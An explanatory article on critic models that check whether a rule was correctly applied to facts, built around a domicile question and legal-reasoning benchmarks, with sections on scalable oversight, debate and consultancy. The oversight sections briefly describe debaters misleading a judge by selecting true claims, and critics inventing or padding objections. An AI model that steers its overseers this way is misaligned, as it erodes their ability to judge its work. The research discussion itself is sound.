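# Critic Models That Check How a Rule Was Applied to the Facts

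## Critic models, and what it is to misapply a rule

A critic model is an AI system, nearly always a large language model, that reads a question and a proposed answer, usually from another model, and writes out what is wrong with the answer. Developers build critics because models now produce so much difficult work that people struggle to check it. A well-known early critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find mistakes in computer code. The reviewer is the person who decides whether the answer is right, with or without a critic's help.

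Much of the work people give language models is applying rules to facts, such as deciding whether a claimant is eligible for a benefit or whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe. A model makes a citation error when it chooses a rule that does not govern the case, misquotes a rule, or invents one. It makes an application error when it cites the right rule and states it correctly but applies it wrongly to the facts. Anyone with access to the rulebook can catch a citation error by looking up the rule. That check won't reveal an application error, so application errors are a natural use for a critic model.

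### Marla's domicile

American law students learn to split a decision into issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks for language models, uses the same split. The issue is the legal question that the facts raise. The rule states the conditions for some legal outcome. In the application step, the lawyer picks out the facts that bear on those conditions and works out whether they meet them. The conclusion is the outcome that follows. *MASLegalBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems made of several models, treats application as the core of the method because the answer is worked out in that step.

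A question from a civil procedure textbook illustrates the steps. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave models 175 such questions, each preceded by the relevant law so that the models didn't have to recall it.

Marla grew up in Montana. After high school she moved to Colorado for a two-year hairstyling programme in Denver. She wasn't sure she wanted to be a stylist, but she was eager to get away from home. If she liked the programme, she would stay and then find a job in Denver or elsewhere in the West, possibly Montana. If she didn't, she would drop out and try to find a job, preferably in Denver. Her Denver apartment had a six-month lease. Which state is she now a citizen of? Her citizenship matters because a US federal court can hear certain state-law claims between citizens of different states.

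For this purpose a person's citizenship follows her domicile, which is the most recent state where she has resided with the intent to remain indefinitely. "Indefinitely" here means with no intent to leave at a definite time or when a definite event occurs; she need not intend to stay forever. In the textbook's contrasting example, Acari, from Hawaii, takes a one-year acting job in California and plans to go to New York afterwards. He keeps his Hawaii domicile because he has a fixed plan to leave California and does not yet live in New York.

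The expert answer for Marla is Colorado. Her programme has an end date, but she has no definite plan to leave when it ends. Mishra and colleagues report that many models nonetheless answer Montana because the programme lasts only two years. The mistake is easy to make when Acari's case is on the same page, because his job also has an end date, but Acari has already decided to leave.

| Step | Expert's decision | With a citation error | With an application error |
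|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Which state is Marla a citizen of? | Which state is Marla a citizen of? | Which state is Marla a citizen of? |
| Rule | The last state where she resided, intending to remain indefinitely | The last state where she resided, intending to remain *permanently* | The last state where she resided, intending to remain indefinitely |
| Application | She has no definite plan to leave Colorado | She may well move on after the programme | The programme ends after two years |
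| Conclusion | Colorado | Montana | Montana |

In the citation-error column, the reasoning follows correctly from the misquoted rule. The only error is one wrong word, which a reviewer will find by comparing the quotation with the source. Other citation errors are cruder. A model might wrongly use the test for corporations, which depends on where a company's senior officers direct its business and which Guha and colleagues use as a worked example. It might also invent a precedent or cite a superseded law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) classifies the errors of models that cite an earlier statute where a newer Civil Code governs, or the newer Code where the earlier statute governs.

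The two kinds of error are harder to separate than the table suggests. A model that confuses "indefinitely" with "permanently" might write the wrong word into the rule, or it might copy the rule correctly and then reason as if the wrong word were there, so the same confusion can appear in either part of the answer. Researchers also classify these errors differently. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, a study built on Korean exam questions, make roughly the distinction used here. In a knowledge failure, the model recalls something false or never engages the required rule, while in an application failure it invokes the relevant knowledge but misjudges, say, a condition or an exception. Mishra and colleagues put misunderstanding a rule and misapplying it into a single category, "misinterpretation". Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, a benchmark for legal agents,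 group misapplied real sources with invented statutes, and keep their "application" category for mistakes about the facts, such as matching a fact to the wrong element of the rule. Error rates from these studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

### The forms an application error takes

Most of the common forms can be shown on Marla's case or something close to it.

- The model skips a condition. Marla lives in Denver, therefore she is a citizen of Colorado. The answer happens to be right, but the same reasoning would make Acari a Californian.
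- The model misreads a fact, or rests more on it than it can bear. In one chain of reasoning that Mishra and colleagues print, a model took the six-month lease as a sign that Marla had no open-ended intention to stay. The human annotator objected that the lease alone could not establish this. Dropping a fact does similar harm: a model that forgets her hope of finding work in Denver even if she quits the programme has lost some of the best evidence for Colorado.
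- The model stretches a vague term. If "indefinitely" grows into "for good", the mere possibility that she will go back to Montana is enough to keep her a Montanan. One of the wrong options in the textbook question rests on exactly this.
- The model misses an exception or applies it the wrong way round. Marla's rule, as the textbook gives it, has no exception to miss. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from large sets of rules, includes a case in which a model identified the relevant facts, reversed the exception and so arrived at the opposite legal consequence.
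- The model miscounts a threshold. The federal route that makes Marla's citizenship matter is open only to claims for more than $75,000, so a claim for exactly $75,000 fails. The hardest version of this task in *LegalBench* has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant, and the model has to do the sums as well as compare citizenships.

How much room there is for such mistakes depends on the question. Kim and colleagues grade questions on four levels by the application they demand. At the first level, the recalled rule is itself the answer. At the second, the question explicitly states how the rule corresponds to the case. At the third, a single rule applies, but the solver must judge whether the facts satisfy its condition. At the fourth, two or more competing rules could govern the case. Marla's question is at the third level, because nobody disputes which rule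 applies and the solver only has to judge whether her plans count as open-ended.

A model can misapply a rule and still reach the right answer. Mishra and colleagues show a small model, Mistral-7B, choosing Colorado partly because Marla intended to stay *for the duration of her programme*, even though the rule excludes stays with an end date. A reviewer who marks only the final answer will pass this response, but a critic that reads the steps should object to it. Whether that objection is useful or a nuisance depends on what the reviewer has to decide.

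### The same line in court

Judges have long separated a wrong rule from a right rule badly applied, and they treat the two differently. Rule 10 in the *Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) lists reasons the Court might review a lower court's decision, mostly conflicts between courts and important unsettled questions of federal law. It adds that the Court rarely takes a case when the alleged error is a mistaken finding of fact or "the misapplication of a properly stated rule of law". Rule 10 doesn't explain why, but presumably it is because a misapplication mostly hurts the parties to one case, while a court that announces a wrong rule may mislead other courts. In practice, lower courts have to catch most misapplications.

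The U.S. Supreme Court case *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) was almost purely a dispute about how a rule applied to the facts. A family from El Salvador had sought asylum after repeated death threats, and the immigration judge believed the father's account. The family did not contest the legal standard, under which a death threat counts as persecution only if it was "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm". They disputed the immigration authorities' conclusion that the facts did not meet it. The justices held unanimously that an appeals court must leave such a conclusion in place unless any reasonable decision-maker would be compelled to reach the opposite one. The government accepted that appeals courts decide afresh whether the authorities used the right standard.

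A similar distinction applies when state prisoners challenge their convictions in federal court. According to FindLaw's summary of *Williams v. Taylor* (2000), a federal court may step in if the state court reached a legal conclusion opposite to the Supreme Court's, or if it identified the correct principle but *unreasonably* applied it to the facts of the prisoner's case.

Under both decisions, reasonable people can still differ about some applications, which makes critics hard to score. *LegalBench* avoids this difficulty by including only questions with objectively correct answers. Marla's question also has an expert answer, because it comes from a textbook written to provide one. Outside the textbook, a critic and a reviewer may disagree about an application step without either making a mistake.

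### Why a correct citation reassures

In the Montana answer, the chain of reasoning with the six-month lease has six numbered steps before the final answer. The annotator marked four of them correct, including an accurate statement of the domicile rule and a fair summary of Marla's plans. The error enters at the fourth step, with the lease, and carries through to the sixth. A reviewer who spot-checks a step or two will probably find a correct one. Mishra and colleagues think this is a general pattern, in which much of a model's reasoning repeats the material it was given and most errors occur in the smaller part where the model draws new inferences.

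An answer can also leave out the inference. Guha and colleagues have a grade for explanations that are "correct" but contain no analysis, because they restate the rule, the facts and the outcome without connecting them. "Marla's domicile is Colorado, because domicile is where a person resides with the intent to remain indefinitely" would earn that grade. The sentence would sound just as authoritative with "Montana" in place of "Colorado", and the rule it states would still be correct.

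None of this proves that readers are fooled, since Mishra and colleagues studied the models' reasoning and did not measure readers' trust in it. Their human evaluators needed roughly 30 to 60 minutes to identify and categorise the errors in each chain, which typically had about five steps, and few reviewers outside a research project will spend that long.

### Critics, debaters and consultants

For the Montana answer, a useful critic would write something like "The fourth step treats a short lease as a plan to leave, but the facts include no such plan, and Marla hoped to work in Denver even if she quit the programme." The reviewer can check that against the facts in a minute and decide whether the objection is right.

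Debate is a more elaborate way to present objections to a decision-maker. Two models argue for opposing answers, one for Colorado and one for Montana, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as an approach to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's bad steps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from another technique with the same name, in which several models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote, without a judge.

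Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. In the standard set-up, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, the experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so on half the questions the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer. This can make consultancy look worse than it need be, because the consultant must sometimes defend an answer it would not have chosen. In a variant called open consultancy, it picks its own side. Consultancy is artificial, but it resembles ordinary use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

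Critics and debaters can be wrong as fluently as the models they criticise. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for errors in other models' reasoning, and gave it the expert's answer for comparison. One chain of reasoning correctly placed Marla in Colorado but included a step that described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous". GPT-4o marked that step as a misinterpretation because it considered her plans open-ended rather than ambiguous. Yet Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous when they explain why Colorado is right. The objection sounds learned, but it's hard to see what a reviewer should do with it, and a less careful reviewer might take it as a reason to doubt a correct answer.

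So even if critics and debaters can find misapplied rules, we still need to know whether people who read their objections catch more application errors than they would alone, and how many sound decisions the objections lead them to reject.

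## How a critic is built to check the application step

A critic for the application step receives the text of the rule, the facts of the case and the decision under review. It has to describe any application error so that a reviewer can check the objection without redoing the whole case. The most direct method is to work through the rule one condition at a time.

### One condition at a time

The critic begins by splitting the rule into its conditions and exceptions, with each on its own line. Marla's rule is a single sentence with no exceptions, but it takes three lines, one for residence and two for her plans to leave.

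For each condition, the critic copies out the relevant facts word for word and marks the condition as met, unmet or, if the facts don't settle the matter, unclear. The critic then compares its marks with the decision's reasoning and names the first faulty link between a condition and a fact. It should name the first because later errors usually result from it, as the error in the sixth step of the Montana answer results from the fourth step's error about the lease. An objection to the sixth step would be correct but would not tell the reviewer what went wrong.

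For that answer, the critic's working would look something like this:

| Condition | Words from the facts | Critic's mark | In the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She resides in Colorado | "She took an apartment on a six-month lease" | Met | Accepted |
| She has no intent to leave at a definite time | After the course, a job "in Denver or elsewhere in the West (including Montana)" | Met | Unmet, because of the lease |
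| She has no intent to leave when a definite event occurs | If she drops out, she will "look for work, hopefully in Denver" | Met | Not considered |

The critic can then send the reviewer a short objection: "Step 4 fails. The lease sets how long Marla rents one apartment, and nothing in the facts connects the end of the lease with her leaving Colorado."

A vague critique of the same decision might read, "The analysis of Marla's intent is weak and overlooks important context." This is true, but a reviewer can find that out only by redoing the analysis. The same sentence would fit the correct Colorado answer just as well, and nothing in the facts could prove it wrong.

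The reviewer can prove the specific objection wrong. If the facts included a job in Seattle starting the week the lease ends, the reviewer could point to that line and dismiss the objection. To check the objection, the reviewer looks up whether the lease is in the facts and whether the condition is in the rule, then judges whether a short lease amounts to a plan to leave. The reviewer still has to make that judgement, but it's much smaller than deciding where Marla is domiciled.

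A critic can quote the facts correctly and still be wrong. Mishra and colleagues built part of their automatic checker to catch made-up facts. One call to GPT-4o turned each reasoning step into questions, and another answered them from the text of the problem. This catches a step that contradicts the text, but not the error in the lease example, because the lease really does last six months. Mishra and colleagues therefore argue that a checker can find an invented fact without the expert's answer, but needs that answer to detect a misinterpretation. In ordinary use nobody has the expert's answer, so the critic has to judge the inference itself.

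### Vague advice can still help a model

A model that revises its own work can benefit from a critique that would be useless to a person. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Phi-4-mini, criticise answers from the larger Phi-4, which then revised them. The small model only had to suggest a direction, for example that a condition was missing. Phi-4's score on an instruction-following test rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

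Some of that rise probably came from having a second attempt, since the comparison model never revised its answers. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the larger model still did better on this test than with no critique (88.0% against 77.8%, counting a problem as solved if any of sixteen attempts succeeded). The quality of the critique mattered more on hard science questions, where the model scored 92.4% with the best critiques and 83.3% with the worst, slightly below its 83.8% with none. The best critiques also helped when the researchers attached them to other answers to the same question, so they must have worked partly as general advice.

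A hint is enough for a model that already knows how to find the fault, but a human reviewer who can't find it alone needs to be told where it is. A developer who rewards a critic whenever the revised answer improves may therefore end up with one that is good at helping models correct their answers but not much use to people. Jin and colleagues keep a critique as training data only if both the revised answer is correct and the critique itself is relevant and useful as guidance. For rule application, the second test could also require the critique to name a condition and quote a fact.

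### The format tested with the right law supplied

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO*, ran an experiment that bears on whether forcing a model to separate rule, facts and conclusion improves the application step or only makes the answer look tidier. LEGO writes answers and does not criticise them, but its format is close to the table above. The model first sets out the controlling provisions and how they relate, then the relevant facts without any legal conclusions, and then a judgement on each answer option.

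In one comparison, Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 723 civil-law questions from China's national judicial examination, along with the articles of law cited in the official explanations. This left little room for citing the wrong law. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model got 34.7% of the questions exactly right. An IRAC prompt raised this to 37.9%, and LEGO's format raised it to 41.2%.

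So with the law held constant, the model scored about six and a half points higher with the format. The format doesn't account for the whole gain, because LEGO's prompt also contains eleven instructions that experts refined by studying the model's errors. One is that a clause such as "does not affect the validity of" limits a rule's reach and is not a ground for invalidity. Even with the right articles and the best prompt, the model missed well over half of the questions, though it got no credit for a partly correct set of options. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the written analyses were sound or whether they reflected how the model reached its answers. A critic that fills in the same format could also decide first and find its quotations afterwards.

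### LegalReasoner: a score for every step

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a court will support or reject a plaintiff's claim, checking its reasoning as it goes. One model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, lists the points in dispute and then reasons in steps. A second model of the same size, the verifier, scores each step between 0 and 1, and the system treats any step below 0.5 as an error.

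To train the verifier, Shi and colleagues needed a quality score for each step, and they computed it from three others. *Correctness* measures whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic, and *progressiveness* whether it moves the reasoning towards a judgment. GPT-4 assigned both by comparing the step with the court's own reasoning. For *potential*, a model completes the reasoning several times from that step onwards:

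potential = completions that reach the court's actual decision ÷ all completions

The step's final score is the lowest of its correctness, progressiveness and potential scores. Suppose a step gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.8 for progressiveness, but only 0.3 for potential because three in ten completions reach the court's decision. The step counts as an error because its minimum is 0.3, though it would pass on its average of 0.67. A step that misapplies the rule but happens to lead to the right outcome can have high potential, but its final score will still be low if GPT-4 detects the misapplication and gives it a low correctness score.

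After the verifier flags a step, the system assigns it one of eight error types that Shi and colleagues drew up with legal experts. "Legal principle misapplication" covers misread requirements, poorly analysed preconditions and unestablished causal links. Another covers reasoning that lacks support in the facts or contradicts them. The other six concern compensation, unenforceable judgments, the chain of evidence, joint liability, unaddressed disputes and sentences that depart from the usual standards.

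To repair a misapplied principle, the system retrieves the relevant statutes and precedents and checks every element of the rule against them and against the evidence. To repair a mismatch with the facts, it links the step to particular facts in the case file, checks whether those facts are enough to support it, and rewrites the step if they aren't.

Shi and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On Hong Kong cases the results were:

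| Version | Agreement with the court's decision |
|---|---|
| Full system | 80.27% |
| A general model, prompted to verify, in place of the trained verifier | 78.12% |
| No repair for misapplied principles | 77.15% |
| Verifier picks the best of ten attempts, with no repairs | 76.82% |
| No verification or repair | 74.49% |

Checking and repairing together add 5.8 points. A general model with a suitable prompt already adds 3.6, so the special training matters less than having a check at all. Of the eight repairs, the one for misapplied principles matters most. Removing it lowers the score by 3.1 points, while removing any other lowers it by less than two. The top of the ranking was the same on a second collection, of Chinese criminal cases.

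These figures measure how often the outcome was correct, not how many application errors the verifier caught or how many sound steps it flagged. Shi and colleagues come closest to measuring this with a set of 160 steps they labelled by hand, on which the verifier was right 85.7% of the time. That's respectable, but it still misjudged about one step in seven. If its mistakes are independent, it will misjudge at least one step in more than half of all five-step arguments.

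One of the worked cases is easier than it looks. A passenger slipped in a Hong Kong railway station and sued the operator. The system first held the operator to strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness. After retrieving the ordinance, it switched to the correct standard of reasonable care and rejected the claim. This repair is useful, but it only fixed a citation error. The system relied only on its own judgement to decide the harder question of whether inspections every two hours and a recent cleaning amounted to reasonable care.

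### LexGuard: conditions as code

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, took the splitting of rules much further. Their system, LexGuard, translates articles of Chinese criminal law into formal conditions of roughly this shape:

article conditions ∧ clause conditions ⇒ penalty range

The article conditions determine whether the case falls within the article's scope. The clause conditions cover state of mind, harm, causation, numerical thresholds and the absence of any exception. In drug trafficking, for example, selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine with no aggravating circumstances leads to at most three years in prison, while selling 10 to 50 grams leads to at least seven. The system checks the most serious clause first, then moves to less serious ones until one fits.

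Two models, one acting as prosecutor and the other as defence, read the same case and propose facts and articles. Each fact must have a type, such as conduct, mental state or amount, and a link to the passage that supports it. The solver Z3, which checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once, then tests which articles the facts satisfy. If the two sides' facts or articles conflict, Z3 returns the conditions responsible, and the models reread the text.

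The solver made a large difference. Chen, Cai and colleagues scored each version by F1, which combines the share of chosen articles that were right with the share of right articles that were chosen. On articles that define specific offences, the full system scored 79.0 and the plain model, GPT-5.2, scored 69.9. Without the solver to check their proposals, the arguing agents scored 61.0, lower than the plain model. The size of the overall gain is less certain, because the plain model scored 75.5 in another comparison on the same collection of cases.

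But the solver only tests the facts it receives. Chen, Cai and colleagues describe the case of a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine. According to the judgment, police arrested him and he confessed. His history consisted of administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. Both agents nevertheless reported that he had surrendered voluntarily and had prior convictions. The solver therefore found that the articles on surrender and on repeat offenders applied, and the final judgment treated him as deserving leniency for surrendering and a heavier sentence as a repeat offender.

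The logic was valid throughout. The application errors came earlier, when the models turned an arrest into a voluntary surrender and detentions into convictions. The adversarial set-up did not help, as the defence agent repeated the convictions, which a human defence lawyer would have contested at once. One of the agent's printed prompts tells it to support the prosecution's position, which may be a slip. The fact lists for this case contain paraphrases without the supporting passages. If the lists had included the original words, even a reviewer with no legal training would have seen that "He was arrested" contradicts "voluntary surrender".

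### Training cases with the rule held fixed

To train a critic, developers need decisions whose errors they can locate. For code, they can insert bugs, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT. For the application step, they can similarly keep the text of the rule fixed, change one decisive fact or the conclusion, and pair the altered decision with the original.

Marla's case shows how this could work. In the altered version, she has already accepted a job in Montana that starts when her course ends. She now intends to leave Colorado at a definite time, so she keeps her Montana domicile. Combining the two versions of the facts with the two possible conclusions gives four training cases:

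| Facts | Decision: Colorado | Decision: Montana |
|---|---|---|
| No definite plans after the course | No objection | Object: no planned departure |
| Job in Montana accepted, starting after the course | Object: she has a fixed plan to leave | No objection |

Each decision is right on one set of facts and wrong on the other. A critic will get half of these cases wrong if it has only learned to reject "Montana" or to treat every short course as temporary, or if it reads only the facts or only the decision. The textbook's own contrast with Acari, the actor from Hawaii, is less useful for training because his case differs from Marla's in many ways, and a model could learn to rely on any of them.

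The set also needs changes that should make no difference. If the lease runs for twelve months instead of six, Marla is still domiciled in Colorado, so a critic that starts objecting has learned to respond to a detail that doesn't affect the conclusion.

Chen, Cai and colleagues built a similar collection of 8,000 pairs of criminal cases, though they used it to test systems, not to train critics. Each pair has a base case and an altered one, with a record of the edits, the articles that apply before and after, and whether the answer should change. Some edits change an amount or a state of mind, and others only rephrase the facts. Some pairs would need splitting up before they could train a critic. One bribery example adds an intermediary, a benefit sought and a surrender all at once, so a correct response would not show which fact the critic had noticed.

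Such training may be most useful for edits that change a person's state of mind or role. On these pairs, LexGuard scored 80.9 for specific offences when the edit changed what the person did, but only 51.2 when it changed their state of mind or role. The second figure is based on just 24 cases, but it's plausible that a system would struggle with state of mind, which usually has to be inferred from what someone did.

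Somebody also has to confirm that the changed fact is decisive. That is easy when Marla has signed a contract in Montana, but much harder when she "expects she'll probably go home". Developers will prefer the clear cases, and a critic trained on them will get little practice with the unclear ones.

### Vague terms and missing facts

Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether Marla has a definite plan to leave if she expects she'll probably go home, because the rule doesn't say how certain she must be. A critic that checks each condition separately can identify the words they disagree about and mark the condition as unclear, but it can't resolve the disagreement by finding another quotation.

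LexGuard cannot represent such a condition, because its solver needs definite values. Chen, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover open-textured norms, which are standards such as "reasonable" whose limits courts work out case by case, or provisions that legislators left ambiguous on purpose. LegalReasoner's scores run from 0 to 1, which looks better suited to borderline questions, but its training labels come from comparison with what one court decided. A low score may therefore mean only that the step departs from that court's view, even if another court could reasonably have taken the same step.

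Missing facts cause a different problem. Courts deciding domicile in real cases consider many more facts than Marla's textbook question provides. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, lists voter registration, property, bank accounts, family, employment, driving licence and taxes among the relevant factors, none of which is controlling. Marla's question mentions her apartment and a little about her parents, but almost nothing else on that list. A student should answer from the facts given, but a critic reviewing a real decision should mark intent as unclear and name the missing facts, such as where she votes and which state issued her licence.

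LexGuard's design encourages the opposite. When information is insufficient, one of its prompts tells the model to choose the most reasonable default, and to lean towards leniency on anything that affects severity. Leniency is defensible in criminal law, but a default recorded in the same field as a fact can easily be mistaken for one. In the methamphetamine case, the output does at least label one assumption. It lists the seller's age as "not provided" and assumes he is an adult, although the judgment includes his date of birth.

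LegalReasoner largely avoids the problem of missing facts because Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each description of the facts, using the court's reasoning and judgment, until it contained enough to reach the court's decision. They also screened the descriptions for hints of the outcome, but some of the court's analysis got through. In a dispute over the sale of a shirt manufacturer's export quota, the "facts" include the court's own finding that prices fluctuated too much for anyone to judge the sale price in hindsight. Training on such descriptions gives a verifier little practice in noticing that a decisive fact is missing. This matters for documents like an insurer's claims file, which doesn't include a judge's findings.

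## Why such a critic might help or mislead, and how to measure which

Objections that name a condition and quote a fact are easy to check, but they improve decisions only if they identify errors the reviewer would have missed and the reviewer can tell good objections from bad ones. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether to expect this, mostly with mathematics and computation in mind. Some of their arguments also apply to misapplied rules, but others barely do.

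### Checking and deciding

The hope for critics rests on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this "generation-verification gap" in language models to two older observations. In computing, a machine can quickly check the solutions to some problems that it may never manage to solve. In psychology, people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it. Applied to critics, the argument has three premises:

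1. Checking a decision is easier than reaching it.
2. A wrong decision contains a wrong step, and the critic only has to find one.
3. A reviewer who would have missed the wrong step will recognise it once a critic points to it.

The first premise is weaker for rule application than it looks. As *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains, anyone with a perfect checker can find the answer by trying every possibility until one passes. Trying every possibility is infeasible when the answer is a long proof, but Marla has only two plausible domiciles, so someone who can reliably check the bare answer "Colorado" can decide the case. If the critic has an advantage, it must come from the written reasons. For example, the fourth step of the Montana answer goes from a short lease to a plan to leave, and the critic can test that inference without working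 through the rest of the case.

Omissions are a problem for the second premise. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that a model judges well when it is given something to judge, but that listing what is missing means generating from scratch. If a decision skips a condition, the critic can use the text of the rule as a checklist, but it has no such list for an exception in another statute or a fact that nobody mentioned. So critics should do better with misread facts, skipped conditions and miscounted thresholds than with missed exceptions.

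The third premise assumes a competent reviewer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared a model's ability to tell good answers from bad with its ability to describe their faults. On simple tasks such as addition and alphabetical ordering, choosing answers by their critiques worked better than choosing them by the model's own verdicts. But the comparison counted only critiques that passed a validity check. When a critique concerns a misapplied rule, the reviewer has to do that check.

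### Defending a false claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) claim in *AI safety via debate* that when someone can answer the critic, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question in any particular setting, but they give a reason to expect it. A debater with a false answer has to support it with further claims, some of which must also be false. The opponent challenges one of these false claims, the debater has to support it in turn, and this repeats until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

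In one of their examples, Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below a trillion. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the figure for the upper half. At least one of these two figures is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They repeat this on the half he picked. After about forty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

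Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q. When one model offers an answer x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some answer passes inspection. Adding a critic who raises an objection y extends this to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some answer passes whatever the objection. Each further reply adds another quantifier. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, and a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the size of the question, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. They present the theorem as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

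A debate over Marla would quickly narrow to the lease, and the Montana side could not quote anything that connects the lease to a plan to leave.

In their one experiment, Irving and colleagues had a program identify handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Two features of this setup also suit rule application. Neither player could fake a pixel, just as a critic that quotes the facts word for word can't invent them. The liar also had to name its false digit in advance, and without that commitment the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. A written decision similarly commits its author to a reason.

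True quotations can still mislead, as the one about the lease does. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even debaters who report accurately and reach the right verdict can influence the judge's other beliefs by choosing which true claims to present.

The argument fits worst where a decision weighs many facts together. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater wins by showing that one of the opponent's points is false. No single factor decides a real domicile case, so a critic that disproves the point about the driving licence has not shown that the decision is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest having each side state its confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the other side has overstated it. They also worry that judges will keep false beliefs they started with. A judge who already thinks of a two-year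 course as a temporary stay might side with Montana whatever the other debater says.

### When the rule does not settle the case

A critic can correctly report an application error only if the rule has a right application to the case. If the rule leaves the case open, the critic's objection is only a preference, though it may look exactly like a report of a real error. Citation errors rarely raise this problem, because a quotation either matches its source or doesn't.

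The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard account of why rules leave some cases unsettled in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture". More careful drafting reduces it but can't remove it, because any definition of "vehicle" will use general words that raise the same question. The people who make a rule also can't foresee every case. If they banned cars to keep the park quiet, they had not decided whether to tolerate children's electric toy cars, so whoever first meets one in the park must decide.

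There are two arguments against critics that split a rule into conditions. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that nobody can break open-textured terms such as "reasonable" into well-defined factors, so a critic could list "reasonable care" as a separate condition and still have no test for it. *Metis AI* (2026) cites Wittgenstein for a broader doubt, that any course of action can be interpreted as following a rule. On that view, a community's shared practice, never the text alone, settles what a rule requires.

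Hart's own reply is that most rules settle most cases. He wanted to correct both those who exaggerated the uncertainty and those who denied it, and he remarked that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Even on Wittgenstein's view, everyone who follows the practice agrees that the ban covers an ordinary car. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists deadlines, tax computations, eligibility rules and cross-references between statutes as possible examples of determinations that the rules settle.

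How often a critic has to check an open question depends on which cases it is given. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, notes that litigated cases are a skewed sample, because people mostly litigate disputes worth fighting over. A critic that checks routine insurance claims should therefore get far more settled applications than one that checks appeal judgments.

A rule can also be hard to apply when the facts plainly fit its words. Schauer recounts Lon Fuller's reply, in which Fuller asked whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a working military truck that local patriots want to mount there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller thought nobody could answer without asking what the ban was for. A critic that matches words to facts would object to the memorial, while one that considers purpose might not. Schauer reads the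 dispute as partly about how formal a legal system should be, and a developer has to settle that question before anyone can score the critic.

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 256 criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's judgment and two flawed ones, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances and one that relied on unsupported grounds. When commercial models missed the court's outcome, their answers were mostly closer to the rigid judgment, while those of smaller open models used on their own were closer to the unsupported one. A critic that always argues for the letter of the rule could therefore reinforce the typical mistake of the stronger, commercial models.

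### There is always another distinction

A lawyer who wants to escape a precedent "distinguishes" it by finding a relevant difference between the two cases. Hart observed that nobody can list all such differences in advance. A critic has the same freedom to choose which differences to raise. No two sets of facts are identical, so if developers reward it for objecting, it can always find something to object to. For example, it could object to the Colorado answer because Marla is a student, whereas Acari, in the textbook's contrasting example, had a job. That difference is real, but it has no bearing on whether Marla plans to leave.

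A nitpick is an objection that is true but too small to matter to the verdict. A hallucinated problem, an error that the critic reports but that does not exist, is worse. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the paper that introduced CriticGPT, found that longer critiques were more likely to contain both. Requiring a set number of objections encourages padding. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which had models name three specific flaws in their own output, warns that a model may list three points of style.

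The obvious remedy is to reward only objections that survive a check, and to let the critic report that it found nothing. Another is debate, which adds an opponent with a reason to expose a bad distinction. If the critic says that Marla is a student, the opponent can ask which condition that affects. Both remedies depend on someone seeing that a difference is irrelevant. Running a program often shows whether a difference matters in code, but deciding which differences matter is much of the work of applying a rule, so this concern is especially serious for application errors.

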